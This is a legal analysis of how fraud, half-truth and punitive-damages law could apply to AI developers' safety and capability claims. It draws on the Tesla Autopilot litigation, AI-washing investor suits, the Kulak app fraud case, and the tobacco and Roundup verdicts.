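Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98 percent of requests for help with weapons. The figure is correct for English, but the developer knows that the model complied half the time in several other languages. The report might be literally true, yet it would mislead anyone who assumed the figure applied to all languages.

California law treats half-truths as a form of concealment. *CACI No. 1901. Concealment* (Judicial Council of California, 2025) quotes a rule that even a person with no duty to speak "must make a full and fair disclosure" if he speaks at all. A duty to disclose can also arise when only the defendant knows the facts and the plaintiff could not have discovered them, or when the defendant actively prevents their discovery. The plaintiff must show that the defendant intended to deceive her and that she would have acted differently had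 she known.

Outside relationships of trust, the duty normally depends on a transaction between the parties, such as a sale. A paying subscriber would have a transaction with the developer, but the tenant's guest in the boiler example would not.

Courts have also tried to keep fraud law from taking over the law on product warnings. In *Bigler-Engler v. Breg* (2017), which the Judicial Council quotes, a jury found a manufacturer's warnings inadequate given what the manufacturer knew. The California appeals court nevertheless refused to treat the warnings as half-truths that created a duty to disclose, because otherwise every poor warning could become a fraud claim. That reasoning would help a developer whose system card described a risk too mildly, but it would help less if the card gave a reassuring number and left out the results that undercut it.

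According to vLex's *§ 18-4 Fraud*, a speaker who learns something that makes an earlier statement misleading has a duty to disclose it. A system card that was accurate at release might need correcting a month later if new tests reveal a fault.

### Forecasts and investor suits

Many recent disputes over exaggerated AI claims are shareholder suits, and securities law gives predictions unusual protection. Since 1995, a federal safe harbor has protected a public company's forward-looking statements from private securities suits if the company identifies them as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings. Even without warnings, investors must prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false, so recklessness is not enough. The Daily Journal reports that a California federal court relied partly on this safe harbor when it dismissed investors' claims about Tesla's self-driving technology.

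Investors filed seven AI-related securities suits in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Law360 (2026). An earlier Law360 (2025) analysis of the first nine rulings on motions to dismiss found that these suits were no more likely than average to survive, although some lawyers had expected them to do better.

Several of the suits failed on the question of what the company knew. In *D'Agostino v. Innodata*, an investor alleged that a data engineering company had rebranded itself as an AI business without changing what it did, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm*. A New Jersey federal judge dismissed the suit in 2026 because the investor had not adequately alleged that the statements were false, that the defendants had scienter, or that the statements caused the loss (Mealey's, 2026). The investor could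 file a new complaint.

A January 2026 ruling on the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike separates falsity from knowledge more clearly, although it did not concern AI capabilities. The judge found that investors had adequately alleged two false or misleading statements. He still dismissed the suit, also without prejudice, because the complaint did not support a strong inference of scienter, according to A&O Shearman's *Western District Of Texas Dismisses Putative Securities Class Action Against Cybersecurity Company*.

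These rulings apply only partly to an injured user's suit. The safe harbor does not apply to tort claims under state law. The requirement of a strong inference of scienter also comes from the securities statutes, and investors must meet it before they can compel the company to hand over documents. An injured user can often get those documents through a negligence or product claim and look in them for proof of deceit.

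The audience also differs. Courts expect investors to read a company's claims alongside its warnings. In another passage that the Judicial Council quotes, a California court said that citizens have no duty to suspect the honesty of the people they do business with. A claim that a judge dismisses as puffery in an investor suit could therefore look more like a statement of fact to a parent choosing a chatbot for a child. The distinction between fact and opinion still applies outside investor suits, since it comes from the common law.

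### The app that did not work

The clearest recent ruling on a false AI claim came in a common-law fraud case, *Kevin Kulak v. Itshak ("Itzik") On, et al* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2026). The case concerned a phone app that was supposed to analyze users' posture and movement and guide them through physical therapy. Siblings Itzik and Keren-Or On founded the company behind the app, Movado PT Technologies. In 2020 they sent Kevin Kulak a slide presentation describing a "fully autonomous exercise coach" and an app that watched users to correct their posture. Kulak later lent the company $250,000.

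Keren-Or, the co-chief executive, prepared the slides. She admitted under questioning that there was no working product at the time and that the therapy platform was only a "vision". Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick held that Keren-Or knew the claims were false. The Ons argued that the slides were forward-looking, but McCormick pointed out that they described the app in the present tense and never called it a work in progress. She granted Kulak judgment on the fraud claim without a trial.

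Itzik, the president and chairman, had reviewed the slides and sent them to Kulak. Itzik said management had supplied the information and he was "not a technical person". McCormick found him at least reckless, because a reasonable person in his position would have known whether the technology worked before asking investors for millions of dollars.

That reasoning doesn't quite fit Delaware's definition of recklessness, which is being aware of a substantial risk and consciously disregarding it. What a reasonable person would have known is closer to the test for negligence. The Lords in *Derry* would have treated it as evidence of fraud, which a judge or jury could accept or reject. But Itzik had refused 18 times to answer questions about whether the technology worked, and he offered nothing to show that he had believed the slides. The Ons also had no lawyer by then. An AI executive with good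 counsel and some evidence of honest belief would probably get a trial.

Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) read the decision as a sign that Delaware courts will not always excuse inflated AI claims as puffery. The decision more strongly supports the narrower point that a company cannot describe a plan as a finished product and later call that description a forecast.

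Courts have given consumers less help on this question. In July 2026 a federal judge gave preliminary approval to a $250 million settlement of claims that Apple had misrepresented the AI features of new iPhones, according to Mealey's *Judge Grants Preliminary OK To $250M Settlement For Apple's Misleading AI Claims* (2026). The settlement did not establish that Apple had lied. Public authorities have also brought cases. The National Law Review describes Operation AI Comply, a Federal Trade Commission campaign, and criminal charges against two executives over their companies' AI claims.

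### How courts infer knowledge

Few defendants admit as much as Keren-Or On did, so plaintiffs usually have to prove knowledge from circumstances.

The first thing to establish is what the developer knew when it made the statement, because later discoveries do not make an earlier statement dishonest. In a separate shareholder suit, 9to5Mac reported, Apple argued that there was no proof it knew, when it discussed AI at a June 2024 conference, that two Siri features would take longer than expected. A plaintiff can rebut that kind of argument with a dated test report. Even a Law360 guide for defense lawyers accepts that a puffery defense will not protect a statement made close in time to contrary data, or one that combines aspirational language with hard numbers.

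Specific claims also make a developer's ignorance harder to believe. A developer that publishes a failure rate to one decimal place has presumably looked at the results, and so probably saw the bad ones. Internal data that contradict the claim are the most direct evidence of what the developer knew, though their weight depends on how conclusive they were and whether they reached the people who approved the statement.

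Motive alone is weaker evidence, since every company wants to sell its product. In *Derry*, the tramway's contractor had given some directors the shares they needed to qualify for their posts, so they could gain from the venture without risking their own money. Bramwell strongly disapproved, but still found no fraud. Motive is more useful evidence when it explains why someone left a fact out. The directors' own lawyers accepted that it would have been fraud to suppress the need for the Board's consent in order to "make the bait more alluring". Lord Halsbury regretted that the court had not heard from the person who drafted the prospectus or learned why the steam claim became so prominent. Today a plaintiff could ask for the drafts of a system card, and a warning deleted just before release would be powerful evidence.

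Destroyed records may suggest that a company had something to hide. In *Kulak*, the company's founders deleted most employees' email accounts and described several of their phones as lost or broken. But McCormick put off deciding whether to infer anything from the missing evidence, because she could not yet tell how much its loss had harmed Kulak's case. Destroying records is also stronger evidence of what a company knew at that point than of what it knew when it made the statement, which may have been much earlier.

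### When the state of mind is bad enough to punish

California's punitive damages statute, section 3294 of the Civil Code, defines fraud more narrowly than *Derry* does. It requires an intentional misrepresentation, deceit or concealment of a material fact known to the defendant, made with the intent to deprive someone of property or legal rights or to cause some other injury. A marketing manager who never checked whether a safety claim was true might be liable for deceit and still fall outside this definition.

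A person physically injured by an AI system may find malice easier to prove than fraud, because a developer that lies to win customers seldom wants to hurt them. Malice includes despicable conduct carried on with a willful and conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety. Oppression, the remaining ground, means subjecting someone to cruel and unjust hardship in conscious disregard of their rights. The test for "despicable" is demanding, since the jury instruction describes conduct so vile or contemptible that reasonable people would despise it. The statute also requires clear and convincing evidence, which the Judicial Council explains to jurors as meaning that a fact must be highly probable.

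Under the Florida Statutes' *Pleading in civil actions; claim for punitive damages* (2024), a plaintiff cannot claim punitive damages until she has shown a reasonable basis for them with evidence. This is harder when the developer holds the evidence, although the statute requires courts to be liberal in allowing her to look for it.

At trial, a Florida plaintiff must prove intentional misconduct or gross negligence by clear and convincing evidence. Intentional misconduct requires actual knowledge that the conduct was wrong and that injury was highly probable. Gross negligence means conduct so reckless or careless that it amounts to conscious disregard of, or indifference to, the life, safety or rights of the people exposed to it. Fraud is not a separate ground, so a false safety claim matters mainly as evidence of what the developer knew. Once past the pleading stage, a plaintiff may have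 an easier task in Florida than in California, because gross negligence includes indifference and the Florida statute does not require despicable conduct. Florida, like California, sets additional conditions before a company has to pay punitive damages for an employee's conduct.

### Three statements about one model

Suppose a developer releases a model after internal tests showed that it often writes working attack code for hackers. The developer publishes three statements about the model.

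"Safety is our priority" is puffery, because companies of every kind say it and no one agrees on how to measure a priority. Emails showing that managers put the launch date first would probably not make the statement an actionable lie, though a plaintiff could use them to show conscious disregard of danger. "No model ships without our safety team's approval" would not be puffery, because a court could check whether it was true.

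"We tested this model for hacking risks" is a statement of fact. If nobody ran the tests and the writer knew it, the statement is a lie. If the writer never asked whether the tests were run, the statement shows indifference to the truth. If the staff honestly tested the wrong version, it is negligence at most. Here the developer did run the tests, so the sentence is literally true, but it is a half-truth because customers would take it as reassurance and the developer left out that the model failed. A paying customer would have a good argument that the developer had to disclose the result.

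Whether "We believe the risk is low" is honest depends on what the developer thought and why. If the people who approved the sentence privately thought the risk was high, they lied about their belief. If they had added a filter that blocked the attack code and checked that it worked, their opinion was honest, even if hackers later got around the filter. The hardest case is a team that sincerely dismissed the tests as unrealistic and did not mention them. Under the reasoning in *Omnicare*, the sentence could mislead because readers would assume that the tests supported it. It would be deceit only if the team knew it was giving that false impression or did not care whether it was. To award punitive damages for fraud in California, a jury would have to find it highly probable that the team meant to mislead.

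## Why have courts disagreed about Tesla's claims for Autopilot?

Courts in Florida and California have reached very different results on much the same public claims about Tesla's Autopilot. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to let a dead driver's family seek punitive damages. Six months later a federal jury in Miami, also applying Florida law, awarded $200 million in punitive damages over another fatal crash. California judges let two fraud claims over Autopilot proceed, but investors who sued over Tesla's statements about self-driving never reached a trial.

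### What Tesla told drivers and the public

Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The Society of Automotive Engineers classes it as Level 2, meaning it assists a driver who must still watch the road and stay in control.

Some of Tesla's publicity suggested much more. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes a commercial in which Tesla stated that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. Tesla had staged parts of the commercial, and one of its cars crashed during filming. In a 2017 TED talk, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that in about two years owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove.

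Tesla gave far more cautious instructions to people who already had the car. The owner's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver. Whenever drivers turned Autosteer on, the display told them to keep their hands on the wheel. But Tesla let drivers use Autosteer on roads the manual ruled out, including two-lane county roads.

### *Banner*: no punitive claim

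Jeremy Banner was driving a Model 3 in Florida before dawn when a truck crossed in front of him, allegedly after running a stop sign. About ten seconds earlier he had set the cruise control to 69 miles per hour, 14 above the limit, and switched on Autosteer. The car did not brake, and it detected no input from Banner in the eight seconds before the crash. It went under the trailer, killing him.

His estate sued Tesla and later asked to add a claim for punitive damages. It argued that Tesla knew from government warnings and earlier crashes that Autopilot could not reliably avoid collisions, and had misled the public to win market share and avoid bankruptcy. In November 2023 the trial judge, Reid Scott, allowed the claim. He found "reasonable evidence" that Musk and other managers knew the system was defective, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew About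 Autopilot Defect* (2023).

Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal reversed the trial judge. In *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, Judge Kuntz (2025) applied a much stricter test than the wording of the Florida statute, which allows punitive damages for gross negligence. Under decisions of the Florida Supreme Court, the negligence must be bad enough to support a manslaughter conviction. In one of those decisions, *Chrysler v. Wolmer* (1986), a woman had died when a car's fuel tank exploded after a rear-end collision, and the court still threw out $3 million in punitive damages.

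Kuntz held that nothing in the record showed that Tesla knew, or should have known, that its features were likely to cause death or great bodily injury. The evidence indicated that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met all industry and regulatory standards. Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misuse, as was usual in the industry. Tesla also could not be liable for failing to provide technology that it had not advertised and that did not exist.

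The facts about Banner also made deceit hard to prove. To activate Autosteer, he had to accept a message explaining that it was designed for highways with a center divider and no cross traffic, and he died in a collision with cross traffic. He had also declined to buy a separate option, Full Self-Driving Capability. Tesla described him as a software engineer who rebuilt his own cars.

But the opinion contains very little about deceit. Scott had relied partly on misrepresentations in Tesla's advertising, and the estate had argued intentional misconduct as well as gross negligence. Kuntz considered how negligent Tesla had been, but did not examine the advertisements one by one or decide whether anyone at Tesla knew they were false. So although *Banner* is strong authority on how dangerous a product must be before Florida allows punitive damages, it is weak authority on whether Tesla told the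 truth.

### What the *Benavides* jury saw

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot toward a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida. He was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph and overrode Autopilot's 45-mph limit for that road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him. The car's sensors had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car neither warned McGee nor made an emergency stop.

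The jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share $42.57 million, and added the $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune reported that Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

The jurors heard about Musk's statements because they were relevant to whether the car was defective, although the verdict may look like punishment for hype. One Florida test for a defective product asks whether it was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and a company's marketing helps to shape those expectations. Under that test, it does not matter whether McGee heard a particular statement. The plaintiffs' lawyers also said that even the name Autopilot showed Tesla's willingness to mislead.

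For punitive damages, it did matter that McGee had never heard Musk's statements. According to Tesla's (2025) motion for a new trial, the judge, Beth Bloom, ruled at the close of evidence that the statements therefore had no connection to the harm and that the jury could not use them to show culpability. Tesla complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers opened their closing argument with Musk anyway, accused the company of a misinformation campaign, and urged jurors to use punitive damages as a wake-up call. Bloom had also criticized the plaintiffs for taking Musk's statements out of context, calling this "misleading" and "manipulative", according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett.

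McGee testified that he did not think Musk had influenced his purchase, and that he knew the car was not self-driving and would not stop for stop signs. But he also testified that he had believed Autopilot would stop for a parked car. He had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel. If the plaintiffs had tied his belief about parked cars to a particular Tesla video, they would have had a better case for treating the marketing as part of the cause.

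The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of hiding or corrupting the data from McGee's car, and argued that this showed "consciousness of guilt". Before the trial, Bloom had rejected their claim that Tesla withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. She let the jury hear about the data, but Tesla says she later ruled it irrelevant to punitive damages because nothing the company did after the crash could have caused the injuries. Electrek reported that in October 2025, after the verdict, she sanctioned Tesla for handling of the crash data that she called "willful" and "deliberate". The sanction makes Tesla look worse, but it doesn't link the company's handling of the data to the injuries.

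The jury heard evidence of other accidents on the question of punishment. Tesla had admitted knowing of eight earlier crashes in which an inattentive driver was using Autosteer. The jury also heard about three more recent crashes, and about others in a report by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator. Bloom told the jurors to treat the earlier accidents only as evidence of what Tesla knew, and not to infer that a defect had caused them.

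The evidence included what Tesla knew about McGee in particular. In three months of ownership, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car locked him out of Autopilot for inattention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. He had already struck out once on the day of the crash. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. The strikeouts show that Tesla repeatedly warned McGee, and also that the warnings were not working.

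By the end of the trial, Bloom had narrowed the basis for punishment to how Tesla developed Autopilot and how it responded to accidents it knew about. Jurors may still have been angry about the marketing, and WSHB, a law firm writing from the defense side, warns companies that overpromising in marketing can expose them to punitive damages. That warning is sensible about juries, but legally the $200 million does not rest on a finding that Tesla lied. The plaintiffs had originally also sued for negligent misrepresentation, but the case went to the jury only on strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of fault.

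### Why the judge did not follow *Banner*

A federal court hearing a state-law claim normally follows the state's appeals courts unless it has good reason to think the state's highest court would disagree. Tesla argued before the trial that *Banner* therefore ruled out punitive damages. Bloom distinguished *Banner* on two grounds, which Tesla quotes in its motion. The first was that *Banner* concerned pleadings, whereas she had a full record. The second was that there seemed to have been no evidence in *Banner* that Tesla knew of the dangers, that other manufacturers had shown they could avoid them, or that Tesla could have fixed the alleged defect itself.

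The first ground is weak. Florida's pleading rule required Banner's estate to support its request with evidence, and the estate made that request after the parties had exchanged documents and testimony. As Tesla points out, evidence too thin to justify pleading the claim can hardly be clear and convincing proof at trial.

Bloom's second ground is better, but still open to dispute. Scott had thought there was evidence of knowledge in *Banner*, including an earlier crash that he considered substantially similar, but the appeals judges disagreed with him about what that evidence proved. Their ruling does not bind a court that has different evidence, so the strength of Bloom's ground depends on how different the *Benavides* evidence was. The strikeouts were new, and so was the fact that the car had detected the obstacles, whereas in *Banner* the court thought the missing technology did not exist.

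The two courts also seem to have disagreed about what was technically possible. The plaintiffs' experts in *Benavides* said Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored drivers with a camera, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. Tesla replied that no comparable 2019 car had all of these features, which could still be true if other cars had some of them. Blocking Autopilot on roads the manual already ruled out seems the easiest of the three precautions to justify.

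### Fraud claims in California

In March 2025 a California court ruled that a jury could decide a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation against Tesla in the Maldonado case. Jovani Maldonado, 15, had died in 2019 when a Tesla on Autopilot hit the pickup truck he was riding in. The court did not decide whether Tesla had committed fraud.

Two months later Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, reached a similar result in a suit over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a parked fire truck in 2023 with Autopilot on. Chhabria dismissed the family's concealment claim but let the claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). He considered the name Autopilot misleading and Musk's public statements specific enough to sue over. The suit was only months old, so he was probably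 judging the complaint rather than the evidence. Tesla settled in September 2026 on confidential terms, so no jury decided whether it had lied to Mendoza.

The split between Mendoza's two claims suggests that a plaintiff suing an AI developer may get further by identifying a false statement than by alleging that the company failed to disclose something, particularly when the company has printed warnings in a manual.

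State law matters here as well, because fraud is itself a ground for punitive damages in California but not in Florida.

### Investors and buyers

Tesla's investors also said that the company had exaggerated its self-driving technology. A federal court in California dismissed their suit in 2024, relying partly on the safe harbor for forecasts, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in December 2025. The safe harbor is meant to protect predictions such as Musk's remark about sleeping drivers. Tesla called his statements "forward-looking" in Miami too, but there it could use that argument only to try to keep the jury from hearing them.

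The court dismissed the suit before the investors could demand Tesla's documents, so the ruling provides little evidence of what those documents would have shown.

Car buyers have a different problem: they must prove that they saw the claim. According to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*, Tesla argues that buyers cannot sue as a group over self-driving promises on its website, because there is no proof that all of them viewed the page. Tesla is applying to thousands of customers the same objection that kept Musk's statements out of the punitive case in Miami.

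### The appeal in *Benavides*

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, according to Electrek. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that backs Tesla, lists the case as pending as of its latest update in July 2026.

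Tesla's supporters mainly argue that *Banner* controls. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for limits on punitive damages, adds that Florida should not punish a manufacturer that followed industry standards, worked to reduce the risks, and was less to blame than the driver. Tesla had tested how drivers behaved with Autopilot, and in 2016 it introduced the rule that locks out inattentive drivers. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) says there was no trickery or deceit and warns that the verdict will discourage companies from adding safety features.

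The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, accepts that McGee shared responsibility but blames Tesla for misrepresenting what Autopilot could do and for deploying it recklessly, CBT News reported. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, the plaintiffs argue that Autopilot itself leads drivers to be reckless. The foundation cites cases in which courts refused to blame Apple for a driver distracted by her phone, or General Motors for advertising a car's speed. Those comparisons are not very close, because a phone does not steer the car, and a driver has much more reason to look away from the road if he thinks the car will stop by itself.

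Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, and the parties also disagree about whether to calculate that cap from the whole loss or only Tesla's share of it.

| Compensatory damages counted | Amount | Ratio of the $200 million award | Florida cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plaintiffs' whole loss | $129 million | About 1.6 to 1 | $387 million |
| Tesla's 33 percent share | $42.57 million | About 4.7 to 1 | $127.71 million |

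Bloom based the cap on the whole loss, according to the Chamber. Tesla and its supporters cite a 2023 Florida Supreme Court decision, *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds*, which compared punitive damages with the tobacco company's reduced share. Counting the whole loss can produce odd results, since a company 1 percent at fault for a $1 million injury would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. Tesla seems to have the better argument on this point. If it won only on the cap, it would still owe about $170 million in total.

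Tesla also says that the Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than its $42.57 million share, because that sum is already substantial and none of the five reprehensibility factors is present. The second reason goes too far, because the harm was a death and a serious physical injury, and a court could reasonably find that Tesla's response to the earlier crashes showed disregard for safety. The plaintiffs would struggle to establish the deceit factor, given Bloom's ruling on Musk's statements.

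Tesla cites the federal maximum of $21,000 per vehicle as the comparable penalty, which makes the award look almost 10,000 times too large. But the Chamber notes in its brief that the same law allows up to $105 million for a related series of violations, a little over half of the award. The smaller figure is the better comparison if the wrong was selling one defective car to McGee, and the larger is better if the wrong was leaving a known problem in a whole fleet.

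### Which differences explain the results

| Case | Who complained | How far the case got | Result on Tesla's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Banner* | Family of a Tesla driver | Request to add punitive damages, after discovery | No punitive claim; court did not decide whether the advertising was false |
| *Benavides* | Bystander and a bystander's family | Trial and verdict | $200 million in punitive damages, but not for Musk's statements |
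| Maldonado | Family in another vehicle | Before trial | Fraudulent misrepresentation sent to a jury |
| Mendoza | Family of a Tesla driver | Before trial | Misrepresentation claim allowed, concealment dismissed; settled |
| Investor suit | Shareholders | Complaint only | Dismissed and affirmed |

The investors lost mainly because of the securities statutes and because they had to prove so much early in the case. The California fraud claims got further because they centered on a false statement, and no court had yet required the plaintiffs to prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

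None of that explains why the two Florida cases came out differently, because the legal standard was the same, Tesla gave both drivers similar warnings, and both courts had evidence from discovery. The cases differed in the evidence about the particular driver and car, and in who weighed it. Three appeals judges in *Banner* thought the evidence was too weak for a jury to consider punitive damages, while Judge Bloom let a jury decide in her case. The Eleventh Circuit could well side with the *Banner* judges, and if it does, most of the apparent disagreement about Florida law will disappear.

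### Warnings and industry standards as a defense to deceit

Tesla relied on its warnings and its compliance with standards in both Florida cases. These are good evidence that it did not disregard safety, but they are less useful against an accusation of lying.

A warning can defeat a claim of deceit if the customer sees it in time and it corrects the false impression. The message about cross traffic that Banner accepted corrected that impression quite precisely. A warning that appears on a car's touchscreen after the sale helps the company less, because the buyer may already have paid for something the advertisement promised. A detailed warning about a danger also proves that the company knew of it, which is a problem if the company was denying the danger elsewhere at the time. An AI developer would have the same problem if it listed a fault on page 90 of a system card and advertised the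 model as free of it.

Meeting industry standards shows that a company built its product about as carefully as its competitors did. That can rebut recklessness, and in *Gore* a similar reliance on state disclosure laws helped persuade the Supreme Court that BMW had acted in good faith. But complying with a design standard does not make a company's statements about its car true. If a developer ran every safety test its industry expects and then misreported the results, its compliance would not excuse the lie.

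## How does proof that a company knew change the award?

None of the Tesla suits produced a jury finding of fraud, so they cannot show how much such a finding would add to an award. Suits against cigarette makers and against Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller Roundup, are better evidence. Jurors in those cases learned what the companies' own scientists had said about cancer, and appeals courts then decided how large a punitive award the evidence could support. Proof that a company knew of a danger helped plaintiffs win punitive damages, but it did not make the ratio of those damages to compensation predictable. Courts that condemned cigarette makers in similar terms allowed ratios from about 1 to 1 up to 97 to 1.

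### What Philip Morris knew

In *Williams*, the smoker's widow based her fraud claim on a publicity campaign that lasted about forty years. In January 1954, after studies linked smoking to lung cancer, Philip Morris and other cigarette makers announced in 448 newspapers that they would pay for research into tobacco and health. Philip Morris officials told the public that the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it believed its products were harmful.

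In *Williams v. Philip Morris Inc* (2006), Justice Gillette of the Oregon Supreme Court described what the company was saying privately. In 1961 its director of research stated that cigarette smoke contained so many carcinogens that the company could only reduce them. Internal memos suggested that Philip Morris could not admit this publicly because of the legal consequences. A vice-president wrote in another memo that the campaign was meant to give smokers a psychological crutch so that they would carry on smoking.

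The industry also deliberately limited what it learned. Its research council avoided studying the biological effects of smoking, although the companies kept telling the public that these effects needed more research. Lawyers, not scientists, set the council's priorities. Philip Morris did some of its own research at a laboratory it had bought in Europe and avoided keeping records of the results in the United States.

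Jesse Williams, who smoked three packs a day, mostly Marlboros, believed the campaign. When his family urged him to stop, he said he had learned from television that smoking did not cause lung cancer. His widow could therefore connect the deceit to his death, which the *Benavides* plaintiffs could not do with Musk's statements.

The jury found for her on both negligence and fraud and awarded about $821,000 in compensation. It also awarded $79.5 million in punitive damages for the fraud, but none for the negligence. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $32 million, but a state appeals court restored the full amount. That was about 97 times the compensation the jury awarded, or about 152 times what was left of it after a state cap.

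Gillette accepted that the ratio weighed against the award but thought the other two guideposts outweighed it. Four of the five reprehensibility questions favored the widow, because Philip Morris had lied for decades to keep people smoking though it knew smoking could kill them. For a comparable penalty, Gillette looked to the crime of manslaughter, which carried up to ten years in prison for a person and which described the company's conduct on the facts most favorable to the widow. Manslaughter punishes a reckless killing whether or not anyone lied, so this part of his reasoning depended more on the death than on the deceit.

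The U.S. Supreme Court set the judgment aside in 2007 over punishment for harm to other smokers. The Oregon court affirmed the award again in early 2008, for the third time by Sebok's count in *The Oregon Supreme Court Once Again Affirms a Blockbuster Punitive Damages Award* (2008). The U.S. Supreme Court then dismissed the company's last appeal in a single sentence in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. Williams* (2009). In its reply, Philip Morris USA (2009) said that the 2007 ruling still stood and continued to dispute whether Oregon could collect its 60 percent share of the award under state law. The award survived, but the Supreme Court never approved its 97-to-1 ratio, so another plaintiff could not safely rely on it.

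### Smaller multiples for other smokers

Most other tobacco plaintiffs have received much lower ratios of punitive to compensatory damages. In *Boerner v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Co.* (2005), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit called a cigarette maker's conduct "highly reprehensible" but still found $15 million in punitive damages excessive beside $4,025,000 in compensation. It allowed a ratio of only about 1 to 1. Judge N. Randy Smith described *Boerner* in his dissent in the Ninth Circuit's *Edwin Hardeman v. Monsanto Company* (2021), a Roundup case.

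The Eleventh Circuit, which will hear Tesla's appeal, has been somewhat more generous. It upheld $20.7 million in punitive damages for Judith Berger, a smoker who had received $6.25 million in compensation, a ratio of 3.3 to 1. According to Lieff Cabraser, the law firm that represented her, the judges took into account that Philip Morris had conspired for fifty years to conceal the hazards of smoking. Lieff Cabraser's *11th Circuit Upholds $41 Million Individual Verdict* reports another win in the same court over the same conspiracy. That verdict included $15.8 million in compensation, so the ratio was about 1.6 to 1.

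Courts are more willing to accept punitive damages that are a high multiple of the compensation when the compensation is small. In November 2025, a Florida appeals court affirmed $475,000 in punitive damages for a smoker's estate, although the tobacco company objected that this was 11 times the compensation (Mealey's, *Panel Affirms $475K Punitive Award For Smoker's Estate Despite Ratio Arguments*, 2025). That ratio implies compensation of about $43,000.

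Judges also cut very large tobacco verdicts that they consider well deserved. A Massachusetts jury awarded $1 billion in punitive damages over another smoker's death, and the trial judge cut the award to just over $56 million. The state's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, upheld the reduced sum in April 2026 in *Armand Fontaine vs. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2026). Justice Wolohojian wrote that decades of reprehensible conduct gave the jury a "robust basis" for finding malice or recklessness, according to Bloomberg Government's *Philip Morris Must Pay $56 Million in Wrongful Death Suit* (2026). In June, Philip Morris asked the U.S. Supreme Court for more time to seek review. The Massachusetts court had earlier upheld judgments of $36 million and $21 million against the company, Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

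### What Monsanto knew

Edwin Hardeman used Roundup from the 1980s until 2012. He was diagnosed with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer, in early 2015 and sued Monsanto for failing to warn him. The science on Roundup was much less settled than the science on smoking. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, first classed Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, as a possible human carcinogen. It reversed that classification in the early 1990s and has repeatedly approved glyphosate since. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015, three years after Hardeman stopped using Roundup.

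Monsanto's emails showed that its staff were worried about Roundup but not certain that it caused cancer. One of its toxicologists, Donna Farmer, wrote that nobody could say Roundup was not a carcinogen, because the company had not done the necessary testing on the full product. Another, Mark Martens, wrote that he would react with "serious concern" if anyone wanted to test it. In the late 1990s the company hired an outside expert, James Parry, who found evidence that glyphosate might damage DNA and urged it to run specific tests. Monsanto never ran all of them, and it helped write an article playing down the concerns.

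The jury awarded Hardeman $5.27 million in compensation and $75 million in punitive damages. Judge Vince Chhabria, who later heard the Mendoza suit against Tesla, cut the punitive damages to $20 million in the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 160* (2019). He thought Monsanto deserved punishment because it seemed more interested in undermining its critics than in finding out whether they were right. The jurors had seen no email suggesting that Monsanto officials wanted an objective assessment.

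But Chhabria found no evidence that Monsanto knew glyphosate caused cancer and concealed it, which in his view set the case apart from the tobacco litigation. Hardeman also had not shown that the company hid evidence from the EPA. Chhabria wrote that a ratio of nearly 15 to 1 between punitive and compensatory damages was too high, particularly without proof of "intentional concealment of a known or obvious safety risk".

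The Ninth Circuit affirmed the $20 million punitive award, 3.8 times the compensatory damages, by two votes to one. Judge Ryan Nelson wrote for the majority that Monsanto knew Roundup might cause cancer but did not know that it did. Four of the five reprehensibility questions counted against the company, though the judges also saw significant evidence in its favor on two of them, recklessness and deceit. Nelson put the award at the outer limit of what the Constitution allows and suggested that smaller sums might be enough in the thousands of Roundup suits still to come.

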